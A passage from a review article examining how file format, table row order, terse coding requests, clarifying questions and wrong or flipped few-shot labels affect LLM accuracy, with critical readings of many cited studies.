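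| Workflow | MedQA, JSON | MedQA, CSV | Construct, JSON | Construct, CSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +0.3 | −52.3 | −7.9 | −28.8 |
| Anthropic | +1.5 | −25.2 | +6.9 | −11.6 |
| Google | −0.1 | −1.2 | −5.0 | −3.8 |
| Alibaba | −16.6 | +1.6 | −1.2 | −56.0 |

The largest loss was 56.00 points, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 53.63. Markdown always stayed within 5 points of plain text. CSV lowered scores the most overall, though Alibaba's workflow did slightly better with it on MedQA. The MedQA losses may matter less in practice, because few people would store exam questions, which are running text, as tables.

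Google's small losses fit its documentation, since a workflow that reads CSV as ordinary text is less likely to distort it. But the same workflow changed its decision on 91.6% of the credit card records, so reading every file as text doesn't guarantee consistent decisions.

Changing the file format could change many decisions with little effect on accuracy. Anthropic's workflow scored 55.4% on MedQA with Markdown and 57.2% with JSON, but its decisions differed between the two formats on 16.1% of the questions.

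The decision changed in 63.56% of cases where the evidence changed, compared with 41.33% of all items. In the other 36.44% of those cases, or about 9% of all items, the decision stayed the same, so checking decisions alone would miss the change in evidence. The measure only covers the facts that a workflow cites, which may not be the ones that determined its decision. It also has no baseline from repeated runs, so some of these changes might have occurred without any change of format.

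Zhang and colleagues also report that CSV widened the differences in treatment between demographic groups, with a disparity score of up to 2.00. The score divides by the standard deviation across formats, so one unusual format gets a high score however small its disparity is. The reported maximum must be wrong, because with four formats the score as defined can't exceed $\sqrt{3}$, about 1.73.

### How much the format itself explains

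Some of the 41.33% comes from ordinary randomness between runs. The paper doesn't compare it with the disagreement over four runs of one format, but the results for voting, one of its remedies, give a rough estimate of how much randomness contributes. Each workflow processed a file three times in the same format and took the majority decision, which removes part of the randomness. Zhang and colleagues then compared the majority decisions across formats.

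On MedQA and Construct, the average disagreement fell from 44.3% before voting to 37.2% after it, so about 84% of it remained. One entry is described as a rise in the paper's text but treated as a fall in its averages. If it was a rise, 86% remained. Format alone probably accounts for a somewhat smaller share, because a majority of three runs can still be wrong by chance.

The balance differs between workflows. Google's decisions on credit card records violated the first relation in 91.6% of cases but the third in 36.0%. So at least 55.6% of the records got different decisions in different formats, but those decisions were no steadier in one format than in another. The paper describes this workflow as relatively stable, so most of these records probably got the same decision each time within a given format.

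OpenAI's workflow on Construct made the same decision in all three runs for more than 95% of records with TXT, Markdown and JSON, but for only 14% with CSV. Voting reduced the disagreement between formats from 29.5% to 15.7%, which means nearly half of it was random. But that randomness came mostly from the CSV runs, so the format was still responsible for much of it.

Accuracy in these CSV runs was 69.93%, so if the three runs were independent and equally reliable, at least $0.6993^3$, or 34%, of the records should have been right every time, but only 14% were stable. One of the runs may have failed on most of the files, perhaps because of a temporary software fault, in which case that failure caused part of the apparent effect of CSV.

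Randomness can't explain the largest losses in accuracy, because it mostly averages out over 250 items and three runs. For Alibaba's workflow on Construct, uploading the records as CSV changed 56.00% of the decisions and lowered accuracy by 56.00 points, so nearly every change turned a right decision into a wrong one.

It is less clear whether the model or the conversion software is at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested each workflow as a whole and left testing the separate stages to future work. McMillan (2026), in *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, tested formats without a provider's conversion step. Agents based on 11 models searched files that described a database and then wrote queries for it. The files were in YAML, Markdown, JSON or a compact format called TOON. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across formats, and the difference was not statistically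 significant.

Individual models varied more. The format spread was 1.6 to 5.4 points for five of the six closed models, 12.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 9.8 to 20.1 for the five open models. McMillan ran each setting once, so part of these spreads is noise. The experiment didn't include CSV, so it can't settle the question, but it suggests that changing the file format need not cause 50-point losses when the model can read the file directly.

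### Voting and routing

The second remedy, format routing, converts every file to the format that worked best for the same workflow and task in earlier tests. In the experiment it removed 44.2 of the 44.3 points of disagreement between formats. But this result follows from the method, because once all four files become the same Markdown file, there are no different formats left to compare. Similarly, voting eliminated every violation of the third relation because it turns three runs into a single decision.

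Accuracy is a better test. Routing raised the accuracy of OpenAI's workflow on Construct from 69.93% with CSV to 98.67% with Markdown. It worked better than voting because it acts before the model reads the file. Voting leaves the harmful conversion in place and only helps if the right decision is the most common one. For example, taking the majority of three independent runs would lower a 30% chance of error on a record to 22%, but raise a 70% chance to 78%.

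Routing also takes less compute than voting, since ordinary code can convert a file. But it requires test results for each workflow and task. JSON improved accuracy on Construct for Anthropic's workflow and reduced it for OpenAI's. An update from the provider could also change which format works best. Without test results, Markdown or plain text is a sensible default for short records like these.

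Whether a model should read a file as text or process it with code depends on what the file contains. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* explains that ChatGPT Enterprise processes spreadsheets with Python code even when they consist mainly of text. It recommends exporting text-heavy spreadsheets to a text-based format, which lets the user route them manually. For a table of transactions in a JSON file, the same page recommends asking the model to use code. A program can reliably add up thousands of rows, while a model reading them as text may make mistakes.

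### Row order and variable names

Converting all files to Markdown doesn't standardize row order or column names, which can also affect the result. In *Robustness is Important*, Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a few rows of numbers with known outcomes and asked it to predict the outcome for a new row. They generated the data from a linear formula with ten variables, so the table's arrangement shouldn't affect a good method's predictions.

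With ten example rows, the model's predictions were off by 0.87 on average. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the rows, the average error rose to 1.48, close to the 1.59 from always predicting the mean outcome. Renaming the variables from "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on changed the error by 82%. Switching from sentences to JSON changed it by up to 24%.

They also ran the unchanged prompts a second time to measure the model's randomness. In all but two settings, the rearranged data shifted the predictions significantly more than a repeat run did. The two exceptions came from a version of the model they had trained on 4,000 rows, where the shifts were small.

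Telling the model that the examples were in no particular order reduced the error on the reversed rows from 1.48 to 1.26, but slightly increased the error with 500 examples. Liu and colleagues found a possible cause in Llama-3-8B, which gave more weight to the first and last rows than to those in the middle. TabPFN, a specialized model for tables, is designed to treat rows and columns equally, and reordering them changed its average error by only 0.2% to 3%.

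Row order also affects how well models find errors in a table. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, asked three models to list the rows with errors that could change the answer to a question. They moved these rows up or down without changing the contents. GPT-5 Mini found all the faulty rows in 43.9% of cases when they were near the top and 60.6% when they were near the bottom. Qwen Plus and MiniMax-M2.5 also did better when the rows were near the bottom, each by about 12 percentage points. All three models did worse when the faulty rows were far apart. Letting the models inspect the table with code reduced the effect of position but didn't remove it.

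The proposed remedy is to show the model several shuffled copies of the table, combine the errors it finds, and give it explicit instructions for checking and handling those errors. This raised the accuracy of the final answers by 3.8 to 18.5 points across five models, though the instructions may account for part of the gain. Each extra copy also requires another model call.

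## Coding agents given the short requests that users write

A short request may leave out information the model needs, whereas shuffling a table's rows or saving it as CSV removes none. The best evidence on such requests comes from coding agents. A coding agent is a language model that works in many steps, reading a project's files, editing them, and running commands until it judges the task done.

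Researchers usually test coding agents on SWE-bench and its successors, which take their tasks from real software projects on GitHub. The agent receives a project and an issue, which is a bug report or feature request. Researchers then run tests that the agent can't see to check whether its changes solve the task. Many of these issues are long and detailed, but a user in a hurry may type only "the server crashes on empty input, fix it".

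### What users leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured the difference. They took real requests from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. They kept the first message of each session if it asked the agent to write new code or fix a bug, which gave 1,589 messages. More than half of these were not the user's own words. For instance, 523 were plans written by Claude Code but logged as user messages. Removing such text left 718 requests.

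For comparison they used 1,229 issues, 500 from SWE-bench Verified and 729 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.4 sorted the content of every request and issue into fields. The table shows the percentage that contained each one:

| Field | Bug fixes, real users | Bug fixes, benchmarks | Features, real users | Features, benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem (the failure, or the feature wanted) | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
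| Desired behaviour (what should happen instead) | 5.4 | 73.5 | – | – |
| Reproduction steps | 8.9 | 66.9 | – | – |
| Environment (operating system, versions) | 3.3 | 25.9 | – | – |
| Motivation (why the user wants the feature) | – | – | 8.9 | 96.1 |
| Other (links, dates and so on) | 26.9 | 47.8 | 29.6 | 53.4 |

Among real requests, 88% gave only the problem, or the problem and something from the "other" field, compared with 7% of the benchmark issues. The real requests were also mostly casual (87%), while the issues were mostly formal (94%).

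Users tell an agent somewhat more than these figures show, because the figures cover only the first message and a user may explain the rest once the agent has started. The first message is still the right one to compare with the benchmarks, because they give the agent only one message.

### One task, several requests

To measure the effect of the missing fields, Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark issues so that the request changed and the task did not:

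1. GPT-5.4 labeled each issue as a bug fix or a feature request.
2. It removed leftover template headings and assigned the text to the fields without rewording it.
3. It rephrased the result as a casual instruction, leaving code, error messages and file paths untouched.
4. Software then assembled versions of the request from any chosen combination of fields.

This works only if an issue contains every field, since the method can't supply a missing one. The exception was the environment, which the researchers could look up for 101 of the bugs. In total, 381 tasks qualified, 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests. All versions of a task share the same project, reference solution and hidden tests.

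An invented example shows what one field can do. Suppose the insurance company from the first section has a program that reports each week how many tickets every team received:

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Problem only | The weekly report crashes when a team got no tickets. Fix it. |
| Problem and desired behaviour | The weekly report crashes when a team got no tickets. Fix it. A team with no tickets should be listed with a 0. |

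An agent given the first version could list the team with a 0, leave it out, or print "no data". All three stop the crash, but only the first would pass a test that checks for the 0. The agent might find the answer elsewhere in the project, perhaps in the code for a monthly report, or it might have to guess. One of the actual rewritten tasks has a similar gap. It asks for a fix to an error about duplicate glossary terms "caused by different casing" and includes the warning, but doesn't specify whether two spellings that differ only in capitalization should count as one term or two.

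### Results for seven models

For the main test, Kim and colleagues gave each task one short version. About three quarters contained only the problem field and the rest added the "other" field, the same proportions as among real users. The versions averaged 1,417 characters, close to the average of 1,427 for real users' requests. They are longer than a line or two because the problem field includes any pasted error messages.

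Every model ran three times on every task with the same simple agent software. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved and the changes in points:

| Model | Original issue | Short request | Change | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
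| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

Scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or 13.6% of the original score. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost more per task with the short requests, by about 6% on average. The models took slightly more steps, which suggests that they searched the project for the information missing from the request but did not find enough of it.

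The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. The evidence for this swap is modest, since Qwen went from 1.0 point ahead to 0.5 points behind. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points, but for that figure they counted a task as solved only if at least two of the three runs solved it, and they selected this pair of models from 21 possible pairs.

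### Which field matters

The short requests differ from the original issues in both style and content. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues started from a casual version with all the fields and removed one field at a time. They did this with the two DeepSeek and two MiMo models. The averages for bug fixes were:

| Content of the request | Tasks solved, average of four models (%) |
|---|---|
| Original issue | 56.2 |
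| All five fields, casual style | 56.2 |
| Problem, desired behaviour, reproduction steps, environment | 54.5 |
| Problem, desired behaviour, reproduction steps | 55.1 |
| Problem, desired behaviour | 54.4 |
| Problem | 46.4 |

Changing only the style made no difference on average to performance on bug fixes and lowered performance on feature requests by 1.8 points, but none of the style effects was statistically significant for any model. Removing the "other" field, the environment and the reproduction steps together lowered performance by 1.8 points. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered it by a further 8.0 points, a loss that was significant for all four models.

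Removing the desired behaviour last could have exaggerated its effect, because the steps for reproducing a bug, which were already gone, might hint at what should happen. Further runs with the DeepSeek models make that unlikely. Adding the desired behaviour raised the score by 6.4 to 10.4 points whatever else the request contained. The reproduction steps helped much less. Given the problem and those steps, both models solved about 48% of the bugs, compared with 48% and 45% for the problem alone.

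A likely reason is that the agent can find out most of the rest by itself. It can run the code to reproduce a failure, and in this experiment it already worked inside the correct environment. In practice it may not have that environment, and if a bug appears only on the user's machine, the agent may well need to know the operating system and versions. Running the code also doesn't show which of several reasonable behaviours the user prefers.

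The motivation was the most useful addition to feature requests. Leaving it out lowered performance by 3.4 points on average, though the drop was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues point out that a feature request already describes the desired behaviour by naming the feature, which leaves less to add.

The 8 points may overstate what one extra sentence from a user would achieve. Tasks in SWE-bench Pro come with a list of requirements that describes the behaviour the hidden tests check. The researchers merged this list into the issue before sorting it into fields, so for bugs much of it presumably ended up under desired behaviour. Removing that field would then also remove details that few users would think to write down. In feature requests, the list would mostly count as part of the problem, which every version keeps. That may be another reason why feature requests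 lost less.

Earlier work could not isolate a field in this way. Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, in *Saving SWE-Bench*, also turned benchmark issues into user-style requests, following patterns in real developers' messages. But according to Kim and colleagues, each rewrite changed several properties of the request at once. If a rewrite makes an issue shorter and more casual and also drops the desired behaviour, any of those changes, or a combination of them, could explain a lower score. The total drop in score still estimates how far a benchmark overstates performance on everyday requests, but it doesn't show what users should add. Someone might conclude that they should write more formally, which had no reliable benefit in the later experiment.

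### Stronger models

The seven models did not include the leading ones of the time. Kim and colleagues list GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 as missing and caution that their findings may not extend to such models. Nobody seems to have repeated the field-by-field test on them, but several newer experiments address related questions.

The closest study is *AM-Bench*, in which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or writing a report from access logs, and made the goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Each model ran in four harnesses, the programs that manage an agent's context and tools. There were 20,160 runs in total.

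Averaged over all models and harnesses, each kind of gap did a different sort of damage:

- With an unclear or missing goal, the share of completed tasks fell by 57.2 points.
- Gaps in the context, such as which data source to use, added about 67,000 tokens per run without improving success.
- With unclear or missing constraints, agents completed nearly as many tasks as before, but the share of runs that kept to the rules fell by 73.0 points.

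Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did in all three cases. The size of these drops depends partly on the scoring. Some agents without a clear goal stopped to ask for one, and their tasks counted as incomplete because nobody replied. The constraint score includes rules that the request never mentioned, which no model could be sure of following. Even so, missed constraints are the most awkward failure for a user, because the work looks finished.

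*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the newest models on 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The initial request is incomplete. The agent may question a simulated client for any length of time, then must build the software without further help. GPT-6 Astra passed all the tests on 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%.

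A separate run tested whether each agent had understood the client, using about five questions per task on what the software should do. Astra scored 87.5%. At that average, the agent could still have misunderstood at least one point in many of the tasks, and a single misunderstanding can make the software fail a test. Across nine models, those that understood the client better also delivered working software more often, with a correlation of 0.89. A stronger model is likely to be better at both, so this doesn't prove that understanding was the cause.

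Which model performs better may also depend on how much the user writes. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) tested models with simulated users based on recorded coding sessions. GPT and Claude models met similar numbers of the users' goals when requests were detailed, with the GPT models needing fewer messages, but the Claude models met more goals when requests were brief. A company that uses carefully written tasks to choose a model could therefore pick the wrong one for staff who write one-line requests.

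### Letting the agent ask first

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask for the missing information. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified under three conditions. In the first, the agent got the full issue. In the second, it got only a vague summary written by GPT-4o. In the third, it got the summary and had to question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who had the full issue.

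All six models did better when they could ask questions, with relative gains of up to 74%, which would take a model from solving 20% of tasks to about 35%. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the score it got when given the full issue, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

The gains may be smaller with real users. GPT-4o was told to make the summaries too abstract for an agent to solve the issue, so they left more to recover than a typical short request would. The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which a real user often would not. The weaker models relied on this most. DeepSeek-v2, for example, solved 13% of the issues where it had obtained file locations and under 5% of the others. The relative gains are also only a rough guide, because the paper gives conflicting absolute scores. Claude Sonnet 4's is about 62% in one table but no more than 46% in the text.

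Questions also take time, mostly the user's. Qwen 3 Coder asked about six questions per task and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained nearly the same amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models looked through the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find. DeepSeek-v2 often asked questions about implementation details that the user couldn't answer. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 65 steps per task to 75 when it asked questions, so asking did not shorten the work that followed.

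Deciding when to ask proved harder than asking. In a second experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the models a mix of full issues and summaries and made questions optional. They worded the invitation to ask in three ways, from neutral to strongly encouraging:

| Model | Incomplete requests with no question, neutral wording | The same, strong wording | Complete requests with a needless question, strong wording |
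|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 came close to asking at the right times under the strong wording. Llama asked almost regardless of whether anything was missing, Qwen never asked, and for DeepSeek-v2 the encouragement backfired. All of these models are now old, but newer benchmarks also prompt the agent to ask, so they provide little evidence of whether a current model would ask unprompted. *SWE-Clar* instructs the agent to ask about important details, and *LHAW* (2026), another benchmark of incomplete tasks, warns it that critical information may be missing.

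*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) proposed a way for coding agents to ask for clarification based on their own uncertainty. *CONTRA* (2026) compares this method with its own on programming problems, using agents built on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models. It reports that methods that let the model decide whether to ask, including the one from *Ask or Assume?*, often miss necessary questions. *CONTRA*'s method, which collects many candidate questions and then filters them, scored best with all four agents when each could ask up to five questions. This comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so it is weak evidence about how well the *Ask or Assume?* method works, but the missed questions fit the pattern in the table above.

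Huang and colleagues estimated how much agents could gain by asking questions in their tasks. They replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked something with the average result for the same model and harness given the full description. By this estimate, answers would let agents finish much of the unfinished work, but most of the constraint violations would remain. An agent can tell that something is missing when it has no goal, but it has little reason to ask about a rule it doesn't know exists. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question recovers all the missing information.

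Asking more questions does not necessarily improve results. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), where agents build whole projects from vague requirements, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the missing constraints than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall. What the agent asks about matters more, so *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses measurements of which information most affects success to train a model in what to ask.

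For bug fixes, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that a company could help without relying on the model's judgement by adding a box to its request form where users describe what should happen instead of the bug. Users would only need to write one sentence, and this field had the largest measured effect. For larger projects, one early round of questions will not uncover every missing requirement. In the Upwork conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, about 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later.

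### The same pattern outside coding

In a study of health tasks, missing words also did more harm than misspelled ones. Joshi (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, altered texts in three ways: with typing errors, with words that sound alike ("decease" for "disease"), and by deleting words. The tasks were to judge the sentiment of a sentence, identify the type of disease in a medical abstract, and answer a question about a medical note. Each kind of damage led to 24 comparisons with the undamaged text:

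| Damage | Better, or less than 5% worse | Clearly worse | Less than half the original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

A program deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the words, picking from nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs without targeting decisive details. In one example, a question about a patient's "scleral icterus" lost the word "icterus", which names the symptom. The effect depends heavily on which word is lost, and losing one can even help. The model wrongly classed an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a tumour case, but gave the dataset's label, digestive disease, after words such as "cancer" were damaged.

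Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, tested how rewording affects LLMs on constraint problems, which are puzzles and planning tasks whose solutions must satisfy a set of rules. They asked GPT-4, Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 to turn 11 well-known problems into formal models that a solver program could run. Claude 4 got all 11 right with the original descriptions. When the researchers moved each problem to a new setting, the best models got 8 right, and when they also added a distracting or misleading sentence, the best got 5.

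The models may have memorized the original problems, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that style hardly matters to coding agents. Given the first half of a description, DeepSeek-R1 could closely reproduce the second half for six of the problems, and Claude 4 for five. A new setting makes it harder to recall a memorized solution. In one case, the researchers turned a problem about scheduling car production into one about knapsacks, and all three models replaced the separate quantities for each type with a single total, a mistake none of them had made in the car version.

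The misleading sentences change more than the style. In the reworded Sudoku, the goal is a placement that will "maximise" the variety of pieces on the board, and the models searched for the best solution instead of any valid one. A careful person might have done the same, so part of the fall from 8 to 5 comes from conflicting instructions rather than a failure to ignore harmless wording. The test had only 11 problems, with one attempt at each, so the exact numbers are weak evidence.

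In a larger experiment, too, conflicting instructions did more damage than any other fault in the user's messages. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as tool-using agents talking with a simulated user. Its "user noise" included messages that were ambiguous, contradictory, padded with irrelevant details, or prone to drift off topic, as well as users who deliberately tested the agent's limits. This noise lowered the models' average success rate from 64% to 56% on the benchmark τ²-bench and from 41% to 33% on another, VitaBench. GPT-5.2, among the strongest models tested, lost 9 and 8 points.

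The researchers tuned the noise to do as much harm as possible to one strong model, o3, so these rates don't describe ordinary carelessness. They also required that every task remain solvable, which helps explain why ambiguity did little damage here but a lot in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. An agent can often work out a vague message when the rest of the conversation contains what it needs. Contradictory instructions are harder to repair, since the agent may not be able to infer from general knowledge which one the user meant.

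## Few-shot prompts with wrong labels

Solved examples can also contradict the task description. If the description assigns complaints about refused claims to claims disputes, but an example assigns one to account management, the model can't follow both. In the simplest case, a developer uses the same examples for every input. In 2022, two groups of researchers disagreed about how much wrong labels matter in such a prompt.

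### The dispute of 2022

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. The prompts normally contained 16 examples, with labels that were either all correct or all drawn at random from the task's own set of answers. The random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

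In a task with two classes, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance. But even with every label wrong, the model MetaICL kept 92% of its classification gain from the examples. GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points.

To find out what else the examples contribute, Min and colleagues replaced other parts of them. Swapping the example texts for unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. They concluded that examples mainly show the model what the inputs look like and which answers are allowed, while the model has already learned in training which answer fits which input.

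Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with some changes on 17 classification datasets. They fitted a straight line to the results,

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s,$$

where $y$ is accuracy and $s$ is the percentage of examples with correct labels. The average slope $\beta_1$ was about 0.31, so label noise of 10% would cost about 3 points. The slopes for single datasets ran from slightly below zero to 0.815. On a hate speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was 80 points lower with all labels wrong than with all labels right.

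Much of the disagreement comes from averaging over different tasks. Wrong labels can hardly lower a model's score if it does no better than chance with correct ones, and Yoo and colleagues found that the datasets with slopes below 0.1 were mostly ones the models could hardly do. Including such datasets lowers the average effect of wrong labels. Min and colleagues also report a loss of nearly 14 points for GPT-J on a financial news dataset.

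The way a model chooses its answer matters as well. Let $E$ be the examples, $x$ the new input and $c$ a class. The direct method picks the class that is most probable after the input, and the channel method picks the class that makes the input itself most probable:

$$\text{direct: } \arg\max_c P(c \mid E, x), \qquad \text{channel: } \arg\max_c P(x \mid E, c).$$

Wrong labels did less damage with the channel method, which Min and colleagues used for half of their set-ups. A pipeline that asks a model to name a category works like the direct method, so the higher estimates of the damage are more relevant to it.

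The two groups also used different measures, with Yoo and colleagues mainly reporting accuracy and Min and colleagues reporting macro-F1 for classification. A class has a high F1 score only if the model finds most of the items in that class and is usually right when it names the class. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 90% of posts are harmless and the rest are hateful, and flipping the labels makes a model switch from calling every post harmless to calling every post hateful. Accuracy falls by 80 points, from 90% to 10%, but macro-F1 falls by only 38, from 47% to 9%.

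The hate speech dataset is also unbalanced, so flipping its labels changes how often each label appears in the prompt. When Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on unbalanced datasets, the slopes were smaller, but still 0.19 for GPT-NeoX and 0.31 for GPT-J. They also found that a more detailed task description made wrong labels less harmful without reducing accuracy.

In *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared few-shot prompts with fine-tuning, which changes the model's parameters, using the same 16 examples. With few-shot prompts, switching from all correct labels to all wrong ones lowered GPT2-Large's score by 8.5 points and that of the larger GPT-J by 17.9. They conclude that larger models are more sensitive, though GPT2-XL, whose size is between the two, lost only 6.5 points. With fine-tuning, all three models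 lost 18 to 19 points.

### Flipping the labels

Random labels give a model no pattern to follow. Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, instead swapped the two labels of a task, so that the examples consistently taught the opposite of the truth. An invented prompt for film reviews shows the idea:

| Text in the prompt | Correct label | Label in the prompt |
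|---|---|---|
| A warm and very funny film. | Positive | Negative |
| Two hours I will never get back. | Negative | Positive |
| I loved every minute. | Positive | left for the model to fill in |

A model that relies on the ordinary meaning of "positive" answers "Positive" for the last review, and one that follows the examples answers "Negative". The test labels remain correct, so "Negative" counts as wrong. A model that scores 80% with correct labels would score 20% if it reversed every answer. A score well below 50% therefore shows that the model has picked up the pattern in the examples, while a score near 50% could mean that the pattern and the meaning of the words influence its answers about equally.

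Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on six binary classification tasks. Every prompt had 16 examples per class, and they raised the share of flipped labels in steps from 0% to 100%, with 50% equivalent to random labels.

The smaller models' accuracy changed little and often stayed above 50% even with every label flipped, as the results of Min and colleagues would suggest. The larger models fell far below 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 went from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the 9.7% that a perfect reversal would give, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%.

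Model size does not fully explain the results. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion parameters, but its accuracy only fell to about 50%. Wei and colleagues count it as a small model because it behaved like one, which makes their claim that large models follow flipped labels partly true by definition. The task also mattered, since even small models followed the flipped labels when they had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

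Instruction tuning made PaLM less likely to follow flipped labels. The accuracy of the tuned models, Flan-PaLM, did not fall clearly below 50% even when all labels were flipped. They were better than PaLM, however, at learning meaningless labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". Tuning therefore seems to have improved their ability to learn from examples, but to have increased their reliance on the labels' ordinary meanings even more. This may not hold for every tuned model, since OpenAI also trained text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, to follow instructions, and it did follow flipped labels.

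### Newer small models

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with one to eight examples per prompt. The prompts also stated the task in words, for instance to classify a review as POS or NEG. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct in percent:

| Task | No examples | Eight correct examples | Eight flipped examples |
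|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 |
| News topics (AG News) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 69.5 | 79.3 | 52.8 |

On average, examples with flipped labels were worse than no examples. Min and colleagues had found that examples with all labels wrong were better than none. This may be because their older models did poorly without examples and so had more to gain from seeing the format. The results on QQP, a set of question pairs, fit this explanation, since the model did badly there without examples and even flipped ones helped.

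Krishna Kumar concludes that small models can't learn flipped labels from a prompt, and cites a "semantic override rate" of zero. But this rate is always zero, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures suggest a weaker conclusion, since the model gave the flipped label on 52.6% of film reviews. The examples changed many answers but didn't consistently reverse them.

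With more flipped examples, the model might have reversed its answers completely. One flipped example lowered scores on the sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered them by more than 40, while Wei and colleagues used 32 examples. The instruction in the prompt may also have limited the effect of the flipped labels.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found a larger effect when all the examples share one label. Liu gave six base models, without instruction tuning, eight short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks", each followed by "dog" or "cat". When all eight labels were "cat", the models correctly labeled at most 12% of new dog descriptions, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Liu scored only the dog descriptions. On an equal mix of dogs and cats, a model that always answers "cat" would be 50% accurate.

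Qwen3-8B, the strongest of the six models, had 42% accuracy on dogs with seven "cat" labels and 0% with eight. Liu reports the gap between balanced and uniform labels for this model as 86 points in one table and 93 in another. With four possible animals, three models scored 0% when all labels were the same and 45% to 73% when the labels were random. So identical labels can do more harm than mostly wrong ones.

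Liu argues that a model treats the labels in the examples as the complete list of possible answers. When the labels were five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave these words a combined probability of 42% to 67%, and gave the correct answer, "dog", less than 0.2%. In Llama-3.2-1B, Liu could read the correct answer from the middle layers almost every time, but it had disappeared by layer 14 of 16. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention output of three layers from a run with balanced labels restored 98% of the probability that "dog" had lost.

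Liu recommends ending the prompt with a correct example that has a different label. In a test with seven opposing examples, this raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100%, while putting the same example first had no effect. But because the test measured accuracy only on dogs, we can't tell from it whether the model was using the descriptions again or just copying the last label. A balanced mix of labels is safer. The problem may be smaller in chat models, since using the normal chat template reduced the gap to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved unpredictably with its template.

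### Ignoring labels has a cost

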